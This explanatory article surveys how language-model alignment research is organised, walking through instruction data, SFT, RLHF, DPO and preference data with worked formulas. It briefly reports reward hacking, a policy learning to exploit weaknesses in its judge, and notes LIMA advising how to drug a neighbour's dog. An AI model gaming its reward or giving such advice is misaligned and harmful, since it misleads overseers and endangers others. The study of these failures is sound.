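# Data, training and evaluation as the structure of language model alignment surveys

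## What an alignment survey is, and the three stages it uses

An alignment survey is a review article that collects and sorts the research on aligning language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Many of these surveys describe first how developers collect training data, then how they train a model on it, and last how they evaluate the result. A survey with main headings in this order has a pipeline outline, because the headings follow the order of production. A clear early example is *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which nine researchers at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab published in July 2023.

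### What a survey article does

A survey article selects a body of papers, sorts them under headings and describes them, so that a newcomer can learn what a field contains without reading several hundred papers. It seldom reports experiments of its own. Journals that specialize in surveys require more than a summary. ACM Computing Surveys' *Author Guidelines* require a long survey to organize recent results "in a novel way that integrates and adds understanding", and to emphasize classifying the literature, developing a perspective and evaluating trends. The guidelines also let the author assume that readers know the area in general terms. This is reasonable, but it makes it easy to leave the most familiar word in the area undefined.

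Doctoral students learn to write surveys from templates. In one from George Mason University, the survey begins with preliminaries, the concepts and notation that a computer scientist from another area would need. It then presents a taxonomy that the student builds from the papers they read, and describes the main work under the taxonomy's headings. Because the headings come from the papers, a student who follows this template in a field where most papers propose datasets, training methods or benchmarks will probably use those as headings, whatever the field's stated goal.

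A survey that sorts papers without judgment is only a reading list. In October 2025 arXiv, the server where AI researchers commonly post papers before peer review, tightened its rules so that computer scientists could submit review articles only after a journal or conference had accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). According to 404 Media, arXiv said too many recent submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". An outline of data, training and evaluation can hide this fault, because almost any new alignment paper fits somewhere in it.

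### From pretraining to a chat model

During pretraining, its first and largest training phase, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous text corpus. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026).

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but was never rewarded for doing what a user asks. Xiao and Zhu describe a user who asks for a three-sentence summary and pastes a long article below the request. A base model will probably continue the article, because it learned to continue text. They doubt that better pretraining data alone could fix this, because nobody can assemble a corpus that covers every task or adequately represents what people prefer.

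Developers therefore continue training the model after pretraining. All of this later training is called post-training, whatever its purpose. Alignment tuning is the part meant to make a model's outputs fit human instructions or preferences, and it usually has two steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers gather instruction data, which are prompts paired with responses the model should imitate, and train the base model on them until it produces similar responses. After SFT, the model in the example above should write the summary.

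SFT needs a person or another model to write the good response. People often cannot say exactly what they want but can recognize the better of two answers, so the second step uses preference data, which are judgments that score or rank several responses to one prompt. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, a model gives four answers to a question about living in a more environmentally friendly way. The annotator ranks the advice to switch to an electric vehicle or a bicycle first and the advice to go off-grid last. Rankings are more popular than numerical ratings because it is hard to write a rating standard that all annotators accept and can follow.

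Developers train models on such judgments in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the preference data to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score. They then have the chat model, called the policy in this setting, answer prompts, and they adjust it so that its answers earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in the same year as the Huawei survey, trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model.

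### Two senses of "alignment"

Older work in natural language processing used "alignment" to mean matching the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. Two other senses are relevant here instead, and authors switch between them without saying so.

In the broad sense, alignment means making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", as Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) put it in *AI Alignment*, a survey with a much wider scope than Huawei's. They add that this has more to do with a system's objectives than with its capabilities. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a shorter definition from earlier work, that the artificial agent is trying to do what the human wants. Both definitions would also apply to a robot or to a system that nobody has built yet, since neither mentions language models or any training method.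 The earliest uses of the term concerned highly advanced AI systems of the future, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*.

In the narrow sense, alignment is a stage in developing a language model. Xiao and Zhu divide development roughly into a pretraining stage and an alignment stage, which consists of SFT, then RLHF, then prompting. They count a well-chosen prompt as alignment without training, though not every author would. In this usage, to align a model is to put it through the alignment stage, and an "aligned model" is one that has completed it.

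Jha and colleagues call the idea behind the narrow usage "Alignment as Fine-Tuning". On this view, a language model is aligned if its observable behavior matches what its users or developers desire. They find the idea most notably in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned there that models which can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text are not aligned with their users.

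The narrow phase is one means to the broad goal, and whether it achieves that goal is an open question in each case. Jha and colleagues distinguish the two by asking what someone wants to align, and to what. Fine-tuning aims to align a model's measurable behavior with its developers' intentions. Researchers who worry about AI's effect on society want to align the system, in the setting where people use it, with an outside moral or social standard. A third group wants to ensure that the goals of a future system more capable than humans don't involve taking control.

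These answers can conflict. Suppose a team gets a model to invent facts less often. Under the fine-tuning idea, this is clearly progress in alignment. A researcher from the third group may object that the work makes the system more competent without making its goals any safer, and may want specific countermeasures first. Jha and colleagues present this as an objection such a researcher could raise, not as a general argument against more truthful models. Still, a paper can advance alignment in one sense and leave it unchanged, or arguably set it back, in another.

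### Three difficulties and three headings

Wang and colleagues use the narrow sense almost throughout. They open with the failings of base models, which misread instructions, produce biased content and make up facts. They then describe how OpenAI responded with SFT and later with RLHF. The problems they name after that concern how to carry out these two methods, and each becomes a main heading of the survey.

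| Difficulty | Heading | Remedies in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Good data for SFT and RLHF cost money and time | Alignment data collection | Existing benchmarks, human annotators and strong language models as sources of instructions |
| SFT uses many resources, and reinforcement learning is often unstable | Alignment training | Methods that update fewer parameters; rankings or verbal feedback in place of numerical rewards |
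| Existing benchmarks may not reveal all that a model can do | Alignment evaluation | New benchmarks; language models as judges |

The middle column could serve as the table of contents of a textbook on almost any kind of machine learning, because its headings come from the engineering difficulties in the left-hand column. Cost, instability and thin test coverage would all be familiar to a team building a translation system. In alignment, these difficulties arise only for someone who has already decided to use SFT and RLHF, so the headings ultimately follow from that choice of procedure.

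Wang and colleagues state the aim as aligning models with "human expectations". They also write of human "needs and expectations" at the start of the chapter on data, and of "human values and expectations" at the end of the introduction. They don't define alignment or any of these other terms, but they do define an instruction, with notation, as a pair consisting of an input and a response. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on value alignment in general for rarely trying to define values.

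The survey's three headings do not follow from "human expectations," even if we accept the phrase as a definition of alignment. It has some merit as a practical definition, under which a model is aligned when it responds as its user expected. But the survey's opening paragraphs suggest a different outline, with one chapter on misread instructions, one on bias and one on invented facts, each covering the relevant data, training methods and tests. Wang and colleagues wrote no such chapters. The only heading in their survey that contains the word "bias" introduces a discussion of language models as judges, which tend, for instance, to favor the answer they read first.

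The chapters follow the order in which developers work. The training chapter starts after developers have collected their instructions, and the evaluation chapter starts after they have finished training. Four of the five open problems at the end also fit this division. Two concern creating and managing data, one concerns comparing training methods, and one is a proposal that humans and language models share the work of evaluation. The fifth is how well all these techniques work in languages other than English. None of the five covers the disagreement about what a model should be aligned to.

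The choice of outline also affects which models count as aligned. Wang and colleagues close with a table of 27 "popular aligned LLMs" that gives each model's training method, data sources and evaluation. One entry is WizardCoder, a model for writing computer code, which its developers trained by SFT on programming instructions. The table lists only programming benchmarks for it. WizardCoder is aligned in the narrow sense, because it has been through that phase of training. In the broad sense, at least as Ji and colleagues put it, a score for working code is evidence of capability but very weak evidence about whether the model's objectives agree with anybody's values. Wang and colleagues note that most of the models in the table rely on simple SFT, which does not explicitly bring in human preference.

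Other surveys start from a definition. Ji and colleagues define alignment, name four objectives for it (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality), and then set out their main areas: learning from feedback, learning when conditions differ from those of training, assurance, and governance. Governance has no obvious place under data, training or evaluation, so starting from a broad definition let them include a topic that doesn't fit the Huawei outline. Still, they acknowledge that their areas and objectives do not correspond one to one. The areas follow a cycle of training a system, checking it and revising the requirements, which is also a production order, though a longer one.

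*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* comes closer to deriving its categories from a definition. It gives the human and the machine each a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible action, and defines misalignment as the gap between the two functions. It then divides methods by how they narrow the gap. Value learning builds a reward function that captures what the human prefers, while imitation learning trains the model to copy ideal behavior and leaves the values implicit. RLHF, with its reward model, belongs to the first group and SFT to the second. This division covers only training methods, so a survey that also included datasets and benchmarks would need another basis for those headings.

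## Collecting alignment data

The data chapter of the Huawei survey builds on Wang and colleagues' definition of an instruction as a pair (x, y), where x is the request and y is the response. In ordinary English an instruction is only the request, but a dataset of 50,000 instructions normally contains 50,000 requests together with their responses. The request and the response often have different authors. Who wrote the response matters most, because the model learns to reproduce it in SFT.

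### Data written by people

The cheapest source is the datasets that researchers in natural language processing had already built. In natural language inference, for example, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second. In the survey's example, the premise is that a church choir sings joyous songs to the masses, the hypothesis is that the church has cracks in the ceiling, and the label is "Maybe". To turn this into an instruction, an annotator writes a template with gaps, roughly "Given [premise], does this imply that [hypothesis]? Yes, no or maybe?" A program fills the gaps to make x, and the label becomes y. Because one template fits every item in a dataset, a few templates for each of many datasets can produce millions of pairs. FLAN and PromptSource are well-known collections of this kind.

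Each of these datasets tests only one narrow skill. Users rarely ask a chatbot whether one sentence implies another, and a model trained on one-word answers gets little practice in conversation.

Some organizations therefore paid or asked people to write new examples. The software company Databricks had its employees write the 15,000 pairs in the Dolly dataset. They worked in eight categories, seven of which came from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and the company told them not to use the web or the output of AI systems. In the larger OpenAssistant project, more than 13,000 annotators in many countries produced over 10,000 dialogues. They wrote opening prompts, replied as the user or the assistant, and ranked the replies.

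ShareGPT, a website where people upload their conversations with ChatGPT, is harder to classify because people wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the responses. Wang and colleagues list it under hand-crafted instructions because of the prompts, but their survey mentions it again a few pages later under data from strong models. That seems the better place for it, since a model trained on these conversations, such as Vicuna, learns to imitate ChatGPT. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, which reuses the (x, y) notation, keeps ShareGPT under human-crafted methods.

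### Data written by models

Writing pairs by hand is slow, and researchers soon had language models do it. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, set the pattern with a loop of four steps. (Their first author is not the Wang of the Huawei survey.)

1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 tasks, each with one worked example. A program shows the model eight instructions from this pool, and the model adds new ones. Once the loop is running, six of the eight come from the human-written tasks and two from the model's own earlier output.
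2. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. The model writes worked examples for the new instruction. For most tasks it writes an input and then the output. For classification it picks the answer first and then writes an input to match. The researchers added this reversal because the model otherwise favored one answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it wrote mostly correct sentences.
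4. Filters remove bad or repetitive material. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing one is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Other filters remove instructions about images and graphs, and inputs that appear with two different outputs.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 200. The instruction made sense in 92% of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and all parts of the example were valid in 54%.

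Training on this material nevertheless raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score, which here measures overlap with a reference answer, from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human-written demonstrations, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 scored so low partly because it wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. A dataset full of wrong answers can still teach a model to answer the question and then stop, but it seems much less likely to teach the model to answer correctly.

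In Self-Instruct, Wang, Kordi and colleagues used the base version of GPT-3 to generate instructions, then trained the same model on what it had written. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe the method in their survey as using ChatGPT, and *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* repeats the mistake two years later. Because the survey discusses Self-Instruct under instructions from strong models, a reader will assume that a weaker model learned from a stronger one. The interesting claim of the original paper was that a model could improve by training on its own output, with very little human writing.

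Later projects used the same loop at different scales. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 tasks but uses small open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and took about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions. *ALMA* (2024) expands 5,000 seed prompts into 100 million, again with a base model. Sampling these prompts uniformly at random would return too many common requests, so the researchers grouped the prompts into a million clusters and, for each round of training, took one prompt from each cluster they selected.

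Evol-Instruct asks a model to make a simple instruction more complex, whereas Self-Instruct asks for new instructions that resemble the old ones. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers wrote five such requests for Evol-Instruct by hand. Some ask for in-depth rewrites, which demand more about the same topic, and others ask for in-breadth rewrites, which cover more topics. If the starting instruction is "How do I boil an egg?", an in-depth rewrite might ask how to boil a dozen eggs at high altitude without cracking them, and an in-breadth rewrite might ask how to pickle vegetables. Repeated rewriting raises the difficulty gradually. The method produced the WizardLM model and, applied to programming, WizardCoder. Its weak point is presumably the quality of the answers, since a harder question is also harder for the model that has to answer it.

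Data generated by language models tends to be repetitive. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, ChatGPT produced only 25 different joke patterns in thousands of attempts. Researchers have tried to vary the instructions by inserting Wikipedia topics or real questions from sites such as Quora. To improve the responses, they have asked the generating model to reason step by step, or given it a list of 16 principles. One group kept only the instructions on which the student model did worse than its teacher.

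Collecting data in languages other than English involves a tradeoff that filtering can't remove. A team can translate the question and have the model answer in the target language, which may preserve local ways of speaking but gives weaker answers, since strong models mostly perform best in English. Or the team can have the model answer in English and translate the result, which produces better text but loses the cultural content.

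### How much data, and which

In 2023, many researchers wanted to know how few instructions are enough to align a model. The Huawei survey reports three answers, all from experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, which are now mainly of historical interest.

AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023), in *Becoming self-instruct*, measured how quickly a model stops continuing text and starts answering during fine-tuning. A base model might complete the fragment "What if" with "people had 40 legs?", while a chat model would point out that the question is unfinished. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart and defined the Instruction Following Score as the share of outputs that look like answers. When they fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the score leveled off at 0.9 to 0.95 after about 8,000 examples.

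The survey cites this figure under the question of how much data effective alignment needs, but the figure is too narrow to answer it. The score deliberately ignores the quality of the answer, so a confident falsehood counts as much as a correct reply. AlShikh and colleagues also raised the smaller model's score from 0.34 to 0.75 without any training, by adding a suffix to the prompt. The tone of the model's answers levels off at 8,000 examples, but they found that the content was changing fastest at about that point.

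Wang and colleagues' survey is wrong to say that Zhou and colleagues found 6,000 high-quality instructions to be enough. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained their model on exactly 1,000. A second version added 30 dialogues, bringing the total to 1,030, and separate experiments on a smaller model started at 2,000. AlShikh and colleagues, whom the survey discusses in the preceding sentences, give the correct size of 1,000. Numbers in a survey are worth checking against the original paper before they are quoted.

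For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues chose most of their examples from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and short fiction, and wrote 200 themselves in a uniform style. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these, with no preference training. Human raters judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and generally preferred them to those of a same-size model trained on 52,000 generated instructions. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a format, a view they call the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

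"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the diversity, quality and quantity of training examples separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by about half a point. Varied questions from the Stack Exchange sites worked better than how-to questions alone, although the two sources may differ in other ways too. A sixteenfold increase in quantity made no visible difference. These results support careful selection, at least for general helpfulness as ChatGPT graded it in 2023. They give much weaker support to the idea that 1,000 examples would be enough for mathematics or safety. The Huawei survey cites work in which more instructions helped with summarization and classification but did almost nothing for mathematics and code.

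The third answer comes from the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, an early chat model built with the Self-Instruct recipe. *AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT to score each instruction and kept about 9,000. A model trained on these clearly outperformed one trained on all 52,000, on four test sets. It also outperformed a model trained on 9,000 picked at random, which shows that the selection helped and that a smaller dataset alone would not have been enough.

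These numbers measure different things, so they can't be averaged into an estimate of how much data alignment needs. The 8,000 is the point where a tone stops changing, the 1,000 is the size of a collection experts assembled by hand, and the 9,000 is the number of items that ChatGPT scored above a cutoff.

### Preference data, and a second way to draw the stage

The data described so far has one response per request. The data chapter's notation, a pair (x, y), cannot record that one response is better than another, so preference data does not fit it. Wang and colleagues introduce preference data under training, together with RLHF. The only real exception in the data chapter is OpenAssistant, which includes rankings, even though the chapter was supposed to cover the cost of data for RLHF as well as for SFT. In a survey with this outline, the training chapter is the place to look for preference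 datasets.

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, draws the stage again with preference data at the center. Song's survey appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a publication of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Song complains that the literature is organized around training objectives and takes the construction of the data for granted. He also uses "alignment tuning" more narrowly than most authors, for preference training only, and treats SFT as something that comes before it. His dataset D is a set of triples:

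D = {(x, y, s) | x ∼ P(x), y ∼ S(y | x), s ∼ E(s | x, y)}

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt x drawn from a distribution of tasks P. A strategy S produces a set y of candidate responses, y₁ to yₖ, and an evaluator E assigns preference signals s to them. The letter y now means a set of responses that may include very bad ones, rather than the one response that the model should copy.

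Song calls the step that produces y response synthesis and the step that produces s preference evaluation. A further step, preference instantiation, converts the signals into the form that a training algorithm accepts, and has no letter in the formula. The formula includes the prompts as P, but Song's scheme has no step for producing them. Song's account is thinner here than the Huawei survey's, since Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct are largely methods for inventing prompts.

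**Response synthesis.** Developers first choose where the candidate responses come from. Offline data consists of existing responses, often from a stronger model. It is of good quality and takes little computation to obtain, but it trains the policy on text that the policy would rarely write. Some methods compensate by giving less weight to responses that the current policy finds unlikely. Online data consists of fresh responses from the policy, which match its current behavior. Generating them takes a lot of computation, however, and a weak policy produces poor training data. Developers also choose which candidates to keep. They can favor sets in which the good and bad responses are far apart in quality, or sets about which the model is uncertain. Finally, they may need to keep the candidates varied, because preference training tends to make a model's responses less diverse. Verbalized Sampling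 does this by asking the model for several plausible answers along with their probabilities.

**Preference evaluation.** The judge may be a person or a language model, and LLM judges have their own biases, such as favoring long answers. Judges may grade the whole response, each step of the reasoning, or single sentences and facts. Grading each step lets training locate the mistake in a long proof, but the labels are expensive, and the model may learn to polish steps that the solution didn't need. Judges may also give one overall score or separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. A single score makes training simpler but fixes in advance how much each quality counts relative to the others. Of the 41 methods that Song sorts in a closing table, 35 use a single dimension. The table has columns for the source of the responses, how finely they are judged and several other choices,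 but none for the type of judge, although Song names this as the first choice to make in evaluation.

**Preference instantiation.** The same judgments can become training data in several forms, and each form loses something different.

### Four responses, four kinds of training data

Suppose a policy generates four responses to one prompt and a judge scores them 8, 6, 5 and 1. The simplest choice, called pointwise instantiation, is to use the scores directly as four separate rewards.

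A developer can form six pairs from the scores 8, 6, 5 and 1: 8 over 6, 8 over 5, 8 over 1, 6 over 5, 6 over 1 and 5 over 1. Keeping only the best and the worst leaves one pair, 8 over 1.

The last option compares each response with its group, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The mean of the four scores is 5, so the differences from the mean are 3, 1, 0 and −4. Song's formula for GRPO uses these differences directly. Many implementations also divide them by the standard deviation, which here is √((9 + 1 + 0 + 16) / 4) = √6.5, or about 2.55, giving roughly 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57.

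| Form | What the algorithm receives | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rewards | 8, 6, 5, 1 | The level of each score and the gaps between them | Nothing from the scores, but they mean little if the judge's scale drifts from prompt to prompt |
| All pairs | Six preferences | The complete order | The gaps and the general level |
| Best against worst | One preference | The clearest contrast | The two middle responses, and the size of the gap |
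| Group-standardized values | 1.18, 0.39, 0, −1.57 | The order and the relative spacing | The general level and the units of the scale |

Training on all six pairs treats 8 over 1 the same as 6 over 5, even though the judge scored the first pair seven points apart and the second only one. Some variants of DPO restore this information by attaching the size of the gap to each pair. Using only the best and worst responses avoids the close calls, but if the worst response is gibberish, the policy learns only to avoid gibberish.

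Group-standardized values reflect only how a response compares with the others in its group. Scores of 4, 3, 2.5 and 0.5 would produce the same four values as 8, 6, 5 and 1, so the best response in a bad group is reinforced as much as the best in a good one. Standardization also magnifies small differences. If the scores were 5.1, 5, 5 and 4.9, the first and last responses would receive about 1.41 and −1.41, although their scores are nearly equal and the gap may only reflect inconsistent judging. If all four scores were equal, the values would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

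How the training algorithms use these numbers is a matter of their loss functions, which belong to the training stage.

### How the steps limit one another

The example began with four different responses, but Song's main argument is that developers can't assume the responses will differ. If a policy has become so uniform that it writes the same answer four times in slightly different words, even an expert judge has no meaningful differences to compare. The judge may also give confident scores that mean little when the responses are unlike those the developers used to calibrate it.

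The judgments in turn limit the training signal. A developer with only one yes-or-no verdict per response has to guess which step led to it before training on single steps. Even when every step has detailed criticism, combining it all into one number discards the detail. Merging separate scores for helpfulness and safety can also hide a decline in one behind an improvement in the other.

In online training, the last step also affects the next round, because the updated policy generates the next set of candidates. DPO can quickly narrow a policy to a few preferred kinds of answer, so that it no longer produces the varied bad answers that make comparisons informative. If the judge has a weakness, the policy learns to exploit it, and the next round contains more poor responses that the judge rates highly. Song advises treating the data as something that changes with the model, and resampling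 the responses and recalibrating the judge during training.

He draws six principles from this. Failures that people blame on the loss function often come from weak or distorted contrasts in the data. Developers need varied candidates before they begin optimization, the judge's reliability limits the results, and complex reasoning needs judgments on its parts. Developers should preserve comparisons where they can, because single scores hide trade-offs, and should adapt the data as the policy improves.

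Most of this is sensible, but Song bases it on a reading of the literature and ran no experiments to test it. He remarks that a better judge often brings larger gains than a better objective. If true, this would change how a laboratory spends its money, so the two deserve a direct comparison. The principle about variety also goes too far in stating that alignment is limited to the behaviors that developers sampled. Zhou and colleagues included only 13 examples of partly or fully refusing a harmful request in LIMA's training data, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. The test was small and covered only SFT, but the model clearly generalized beyond its examples.

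### What a data heading shows, and how bad data shows itself

The comparison between Alpaca and AlpaGasus is a good reason to give data its own heading. The two models share a base model, a training script and all settings, and differ only in which instructions the developers used, so a chapter on training methods would describe them identically.

A data heading also leads readers to ask what each collection method requires, which varies in kind as well as amount. Zhou and colleagues found writing examples laborious and doubted that it would scale. *REFINE-AF* took 20 days, mostly of machine time. Buying responses from a stronger model is often cheaper than either, but it makes a project dependent on another company's product. AlShikh and colleagues describe much of the instruction tuning of 2023 as an attempt to imitate closed models such as ChatGPT, and note that little was known about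 how this affects the base model.

Some faults are visible before training starts. Counting labels would have shown that Self-Instruct's grammar examples were one-sided, and reading 200 items was enough to find that nearly half had a fault. Other faults appear during training, when every response in a group gets the same score or responses become more alike from round to round. A reward that keeps rising while people like the answers less suggests that the policy is exploiting a weakness in the judge.

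Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a rise on text held back from training normally means that training has gone on too long. This sign is less reliable here, since LIMA's perplexity on held-out text rose while its answers improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by hand, using a development set of 50 prompts separate from the 300 test prompts.

Gaps in alignment data may go unnoticed until a user asks a question that exposes them. LIMA refused to provide a celebrity's address. But when a user said a neighbor's dog kept waking the baby and asked what to slip into the dog's food that would look natural, the model recommended an antihistamine and began to explain how to give it.

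## Training: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

The core of a training method is its loss, a formula that turns the model's behavior on the training data into one number. A training program changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce that number. Surveys mostly cover the methods in the order researchers adopted them, SFT first, then RLHF and DPO, and recent surveys add GRPO.

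### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For a prompt x and a training response y, made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the next token in the training response. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product, 0.36, is the probability that the policy would write the whole response, and the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). If training raises all three probabilities to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.15. Pretraining uses essentially the same formula on ordinary text, so SFT differs from it mainly in the data.

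The main limit of SFT, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that it teaches the model only about the best responses, without worse ones for comparison. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so making the good response likelier must make others less likely, but the SFT loss doesn't determine which ones. It treats a helpful answer with one wrong date the same as a page of gibberish, since neither is in the data.

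The loss is also an unreliable sign of when to stop training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained their model on the same demonstrations 16 times. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but later passes still improved the ratings people gave the answers, much as LIMA's answers improved while its perplexity got worse.

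### RLHF in three steps

InstructGPT's three-step training procedure became the standard description of RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses.

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several responses that the models had generated, usually between four and nine. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
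3. The policy answered about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the policy so that its scores rose.

The researchers made the reward model by taking a fine-tuned GPT-3 of 6 billion parameters and replacing its last layer, so that it produced one number instead of a next token. They broke each ranking into pairs (nine ranked responses give 36 pairs) and used this loss, averaged over the pairs:

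L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The response y_w is the one the contractor preferred, y_l is the other, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, it predicts this preference with a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

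A reward model of this kind predicts human preferences imprecisely. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. In a separate experiment, reward models trained on some contractors' choices correctly predicted 69.6% of the other contractors' choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

In step 3, the policy is trained to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

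over its own responses. The second part is a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, which is normally the SFT model from step 1. On average, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, report that OpenAI found values between 0.01 and 0.02 best. (This survey comes from the software company Salesforce, and its first author is yet another Wang.) Suppose the policy has become 10% likelier than the reference model to write each token of a 200-token answer. The logarithm is then about 19, and with β at 0.02 the answer loses about 0.38 points of reward.

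The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the first reason for the penalty. It shows that the gap between a policy trained on a perfect reward model and one trained on a flawed model grows as the flaws get larger and as the penalty gets weaker. It also proves that averaging several reward models narrows the gap, under fairly mild assumptions.

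For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI added another term to the training objective that rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well. Without it, RLHF lowered the model's results on some public benchmarks, a loss OpenAI calls an "alignment tax".

PPO is the algorithm that carries out the maximization. It needs a forecast to compare each reward with, and this comes from a value model, another network that predicts how much reward a half-written response will earn. The difference between the outcome and the forecast is the advantage, A. If A is positive, training makes the tokens of the response likelier, and if it is negative, less likely. PPO also limits the size of each change by maximizing

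min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip moves any ρ outside the stated range to the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of 1, raising a token's probability by 20% brings the full benefit, and raising it by 50% brings nothing extra. One lucky response therefore can't change the policy very much.

All this takes a lot of memory. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a later rewrite of the Salesforce survey, lists four models that must be in memory together: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model. The policy also has to generate new responses throughout training.

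### DPO

DPO removes two of these four models, the reward model and the value model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the fact that the penalized objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1 and 2. With β at 1, the second response's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.40. With β at 0.1, it rises to more than 0.999.

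For a real model nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also be solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the data:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

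This is the reward-model loss from step 2 with the policy in place of the reward model. Minimizing it leads to the same policy as RLHF if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are plentiful and varied enough.

In one example pair, training has raised the policy's log-ratio for the preferred response to +2, making that response about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and lowered the log-ratio for the rejected response to −1. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The implied probability that a person would choose the preferred response is σ(0.3), or about 0.574, and the DPO loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554. The loss was log 2, or about 0.693, at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, so training has made some progress on this pair.

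Wang and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. They call it a training objective, and it is correct as a quantity to maximize. However, they also label it a loss, and the SFT loss and ranking loss printed near it both have the minus sign. Minimizing the formula as printed would train the model toward the rejected responses. In the example, the formula gives −0.554, and exchanging the two log-ratios would lower it to −0.854.

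The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3, although the policy is now less likely than the reference model to write even the preferred response. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that good responses are becoming more common.

Each update also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The weight is 0.5 at the start, about 0.43 in the example, and close to 1 for a badly misranked pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

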